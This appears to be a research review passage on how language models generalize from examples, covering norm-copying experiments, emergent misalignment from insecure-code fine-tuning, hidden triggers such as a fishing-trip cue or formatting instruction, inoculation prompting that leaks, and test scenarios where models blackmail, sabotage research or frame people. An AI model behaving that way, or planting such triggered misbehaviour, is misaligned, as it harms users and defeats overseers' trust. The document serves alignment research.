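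The published instructions complicate this objection because they already require the newcomer to keep its final response under 200 words. If they applied in every experiment, the newcomer's drafts were already short, and the limit probably explains less of the fall. But the modules would still have had to edit those drafts under a limit they hadn't faced before.

The laborious habits could also lower performance even if no module copied them. A lightning bolt is easy to notice in a short answer but harder in one that begins with 26 alliterative sentences. A module that missed it for this reason would break the norm even if it correctly avoided copying the sentences.

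Wynn and colleagues support their reading by noting that the combinations that had copied most in the earlier test had the largest drops in norm-following in this one. But those combinations had also followed the norm most often, so their rates had more room to drop. A module that follows the norm 6% of the time can't lose 30 percentage points. Counting how many messages contained sonnets or numbered steps, with and without the limit, would give more direct evidence.

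The comparison with children is loose as well. A child who gives up a sticker for each pointless gesture sees the loss immediately. The newcomer has to work out that writing a sonnet leaves it too little space for its reasoning, so a failure to plan ahead would look the same as a failure to recognise a habit.

### How much the size of the models matters

The very small size of the newcomer, Gemma 3 4B, can't explain all the results. When a module is present, the model inside it edits the newcomer's draft, and so does much of the work of finding and applying the norm. The newcomer with memory alone did poorly even when it was Claude Sonnet, though nobody had told it to look for a norm. The newcomer's size matters more for accuracy on the questions, since the newcomer writes the drafts and has to use the reasoning it receives.

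The size of the model inside the module may matter more. Averaged over all four modules, Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. Gemma's rate was 83% on norms that required a single insertion, but only 28% on norms with an exact count.

Wynn and colleagues argue that poor prompting and small scale do not fully explain the gap. They tried more elaborate prompts on six norms with Qwen3 8B. The theory-of-mind module followed the norm 20.0% of the time with the original prompt, 21.1% when also asked what the members thought of the newcomer, and 20.9% when also asked for confidence scores. The standard error was about 15 percentage points, so these gains give no reason to think that either addition helps. But neither addition named the senders or let the newcomer run its own tests.

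The evidence about scale is weaker. The detailed results cover three models, all well below the strongest available in 2026, so they are a poor guide to how a much stronger model would treat habits. In NormGym, an added habit rarely misled GPT-5.6 Sol, but Li and colleagues tried this only on norms that the model already handled perfectly.

### Imitation or mistaken inference?

Wynn and colleagues contrast children, who copy pointless acts because they take them to be norms, with language models, which copy without working out whether an act is a norm. Direct edit fits their description of language models, but copying is all its instructions require. It has to make the newcomer's message consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts, and a member's star is one of those patterns, so direct edit is following its instructions when it adds a star.

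The other three modules do infer a norm. The theory-of-mind module wrote that every response *must* contain the star, "side" and "velmish", much like a child deciding that one has to tap the box. It mistook individual habits for shared requirements. This is a serious failure to use the available contrasts, especially as its instructions were to look for something in every member's message.

The results for "gramblix" and "zorbax" fit the claim of mere imitation better, because they suggest that Qwen3 8B's success depended on the particular word. But these results could also partly reflect which messages the newcomer happened to see. Repeating the runs with the two words swapped would help separate the effect of the word from that of the examples.

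## Fine-tuning on narrow examples: how far a language model extends them

The newcomers in the debates read their examples in a prompt. A model can also learn from examples through fine-tuning, which is further training on sample exchanges. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it replies, so it can affect conversations unrelated to the samples. In NormGym, fine-tuning a small model on some norms helped it only a little with others. Other researchers have had the opposite problem, with models that learned a very broad rule of conduct from a narrow set of examples.

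### The same code with and without an excuse

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. The models learned to write flawed code, but they also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

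Six thousand examples are few only beside pretraining, in which a model learns from trillions of words. The adults on the island saw four.

The examples fit the rules "put flaws in Python code", "harm people who ask for help with code" and "harm people" equally well. A learner that used the size principle would choose a narrow rule. If one in ten of a malicious assistant's harmful acts involved code, each example would favour a code-only rule over "harm people" by 10 to 1, and five examples would favour it by 100,000 to 1. But fine-tuning of this kind normally raises the probability of the reply given the request, not the probability of the request. A rule that accounts for why every request was about code therefore has no advantage. In effect, the model learns under weak sampling, where the absence of other cases is not evidence for a narrower rule.

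Betley and colleagues also made two control data sets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses. In one, the assistant answers the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gives the same insecure replies, but the users request insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure coding. Neither control led to broad misalignment, so the stated context changed how far the models generalized from the same insecure code.

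Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching purpose explains the assistant's behaviour without implying malice. Suppose a malicious assistant inserts a flaw 80% of the time and a well-meaning one does so by mistake 5% of the time. An unrequested flaw then favours malice by 16 to 1. If both assistants supply a flaw 80% of the time when the user asks for one, the ratio is 1, and even 6,000 examples give no evidence of malice either way. People also use a stated purpose to decide what a rule covers, as they did with the ban on cannonballing.

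But the effect had not disappeared completely. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching data seven times, and the resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. They then wrapped each question in text that resembled the training requests. The text mentioned preparing materials for a class and ended with a note about legitimate purposes. With this wording, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, and one answer to a question about gender roles said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either version. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% misaligned answers.

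If the teaching purpose had fully explained the flaws, mentioning a class should not have brought the misalignment back. The control also gave the users an excuse and changed the wording of every request at the same time, so GPT-4.1 may have behaved well on ordinary questions partly because they lacked that wording. Researchers could test this by having users state an equally long purpose that doesn't excuse the flaw, such as code for a hospital's website. The existing control shows that context can change how broadly a model applies what it learns, but not that the model understood the excuse.

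### Narrow in situation, wide in conduct

Ordinary examples can also limit where a model misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with harmless chats, then asked the model the eight questions with and without an instruction to write its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the coding prompt, up to 90% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
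|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even when only a tenth of the data was harmless, the models behaved well on the ordinary questions. But the format of the answer alone could bring the misalignment back. Training GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless chats after the insecure code, instead of mixing them in, reduced its misalignment rate with the coding prompt to 0.41%, compared with 0% for a model never trained on the insecure code.

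In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and every poisonous recipe contained fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The harmless recipes worked like the contrasting cases on the bus. They differed from the poisonous ones in having no fish, so they taught the model when to cause harm. But nothing in the data limited the harm to poisoned food, and the model extended it to other bad conduct. A norm's scope includes both situations and acts, and examples can narrow one without narrowing the other.

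### Adding a line that accounts for the behaviour

In inoculation prompting, a developer adds a line requesting or describing the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this on maths questions with answers in capitalised Spanish. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals for unrelated questions. When the training examples included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

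They propose that the line makes the Spanish less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change. Fine-tuning tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log P(reply | prompt)

Suppose the model chooses only between Spanish and English, and let p be its probability of choosing Spanish. Each Spanish example pushes the model towards Spanish with a strength proportional to 1 − p. Without the line, p might be 0.01, so 1 − p is 0.99. With the line, p might already be 0.95, so 1 − p is 0.05 and the push is about a twentieth as strong. The line doesn't mention capitals, so their probability stays low and the model still learns to use them.

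An experiment with invented associations supports this explanation. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on replies in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" during this training limited the learning of Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals.

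The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from the insecure code, although the models still wrote insecure code without the line. A line saying that the assistant's code often has a subtle error also worked. A very similar line that only said the assistant writes code for users did not, so the effect depended on the line's content. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues suggest that the teaching requests in the earlier control worked as a kind of inoculation.

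Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, proposes testing candidate lines before training and choosing the one that brings out the unwanted behaviour most strongly. This follows from the idea of surprise, since the line that best predicts the behaviour leaves the model the least to learn.

### Where inoculation leaks

Inoculation can tie the behaviour to the added line instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with 3,000 ordinary exchanges. The 90 questions shared a formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies when a test question included that instruction.

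The researchers then repeated the training with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of the ten training runs, the model called itself Hitler at most 1% of the time when a test question had the formatting instruction but no added line. Putting the line back raised the rate to nearly 100%. The model also called itself Hitler at substantial rates when the added line was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. Results varied a lot between runs, and with a different inoculation line, the behavior appeared only when the test prompt closely resembled that line.

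Training a model on its own replies reduced misalignment in one test. GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a line in the prompts that asked for wrong answers. When that exact line was repeated in testing, 11.6% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Training on its own answers also stopped prompts with similar wording from causing misalignment. The surprise account would predict this, because a model's own replies should be less surprising to it. But the method did not work reliably for other models.

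*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried an invented token in place of ordinary words. Every cue in one set of tests still raised misalignment, and even negating the inoculation line often brought the bad behaviour back. Since nobody uses the token in everyday prompts, this suggests that the problem is not only that such prompts resemble the inoculation line.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back the unwanted trait most strongly when they produce internal activity most like that produced by the original inoculation line. This similarity predicted the effect better than textual similarity alone. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore tries to give the model better contrasts by adding the inoculation line only to examples that contain the trait, and giving the clean examples various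 other lines, including direct negations. From such data, a model could in principle learn that "never write in capitals" goes with ordinary replies.

### Training on reasons

The reverse problem is how to make a model extend good conduct widely. Examples may not be enough, because each can fit several principles. Refusing to blackmail an engineer, for instance, fits both "don't threaten people" and "don't mention private emails". *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a person who marks one of two replies as better may have several unrelated or even conflicting reasons.

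*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training data at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had a tempting but unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model chose it.

| Additional training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
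| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples whose replies reason more about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The second and third rows come closest to comparing examples that include reasons with examples alone. The assistant resists the temptation in both, but it explains why more often in the third. The researchers got these explanations by giving the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as to be honest and transparent, which they removed before training. The results were similar when they filtered the data sets to the same number of examples.

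The advice data is a stronger test of how far a model extends its examples, because in that data a user faces a dilemma and the assistant only talks, whereas in the tests the assistant itself faces the temptation and can act on it with software tools. A reason such as "don't coerce people to protect yourself" applies to both, even though the actions have little in common. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour than the models trained on scenarios like those in the tests.

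But the last row suggests that reasons alone don't explain the improvement. The writer of the unrevised advice had already been told to follow Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. That advice presumably gave reasons too, yet training on it barely helped. In the final rewrite, Claude read the relevant part of the constitution and revised each reply to fit it as closely as possible. The benefit may therefore come from better judgments or more consistent replies as well as from the explanations. A cleaner comparison would delete only the reasons from the best replies. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues also got mixed results from training on written reasons.

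Kutasov and colleagues also mention a technique that works like inoculation in reverse. They placed examples of very good conduct after a line describing an assistant that stops at nothing to achieve its goals, and misaligned behaviour fell further. The surprise account predicts this too, because good conduct is unexpected after such a line, so the model has more to learn from it.

General documents about an AI's principles are less clearly effective. Anthropic trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs made little difference in realistic tests of chat and agents. It had effects in settings similar to the documents, but these tended to disappear after the model's later training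 in reasoning. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that a model will follow a principle because it was trained on documents about it.

Two other papers measure more directly how far a lesson extends, by training on some standards and testing on others. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains on 125 principles and tests on 16 others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trains models on one value at a time and measures how their adherence to many other values changes.

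### Which rule a model prefers when several fit

A model can learn to misbehave only in a narrow area, but it may need extra pressure during training to do so. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report that general misbehavior is a more efficient and more stable solution than narrow misbehavior. Roughly, when the model learns to misbehave generally, it can fit the examples with a smaller change to its weights, and small disturbances do less damage to the result. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict that narrow training would have such broad effects.

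A rule that is simple for a model may not be simple for a person. Changing its general behaviour may be simpler for a model than adding an exception for code, even though "write flawed code" looks narrower and simpler to a person than "be malicious". In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show on quite different tasks that a preference for simplicity can also lead a model to a shortcut when it could have learned the true rule. A model that can represent the right rule may still not learn it if training favours another rule that fits the same examples.

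The form of the examples also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote harmful advice as code and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when the data was in code form. The models may have extended the behaviour to whatever resembled their training data, and code resembles the conversational test questions less than advice does.

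To measure this resemblance, the researchers ran 822 ordinary prompts through the models before fine-tuning and compared the internal activity from each prompt with the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, prompts whose activity was closer to that average tended to draw more harmful replies. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

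That figure overstates how well the method would predict a reply to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged results over groups of up to 20 prompts. They also reported the layer of each model with the best correlation, though the pattern held across many layers. The result still supports the idea that training on harmful examples affects nearby prompts most and distant ones least.

### Is the model inferring a norm?

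One could describe emergent misalignment as inferring a bad norm. On this view, a model trained on examples of an assistant deceiving users infers that it should be the kind of assistant that harms people. The teaching control and the finding that an inoculation line has to describe the behaviour both fit this description well. Some researchers similarly say that the model takes on an evil persona.

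Li, Dai and colleagues dispute the persona account. If fine-tuning had given the model a generally evil character, its replies should have been about as harmful far from the training data as near it. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.08 when they told the original models to act evil, but −0.75 after fine-tuning. But in Olmo, one of the four models, it was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the correlation did not distinguish the two.

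Other results are harder to describe as inferring a norm. In Tan, Woodruff and colleagues' study, training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some misalignment, although nobody in the examples does anything wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues found that adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the reply was, yet no plausible norm depends on such tokens. A learner that had understood a norm should also not have treated "never adopt any unexpected characters" as a reason to adopt one.

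The word "norm" also implies a community whose members hold each other to a standard, and a distinction between what someone does and what they ought to do. The training data in these experiments contains neither. Fine-tuning can make a reply more probable whether or not the model represents it as required. To explain most of these results, it is enough to say that the model extends a behaviour to similar prompts and that training favours small changes that fit the data.

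Similarity between prompts, though, explains where the behaviour appears much better than it explains which behaviour appears. A model trained on insecure code often gave harmful advice in ordinary English rather than, say, answering every question in Python. One possible reason, based on Soligo and colleagues' finding, is that pretraining has already linked many kinds of harmful conduct, so strengthening one strengthens the rest. But those links may depend on the fine-tuning data. Li, Dai and colleagues took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed a pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment, and its misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the pattern they had found in a model trained on insecure code, the medical model's rate rose to 15.3%.
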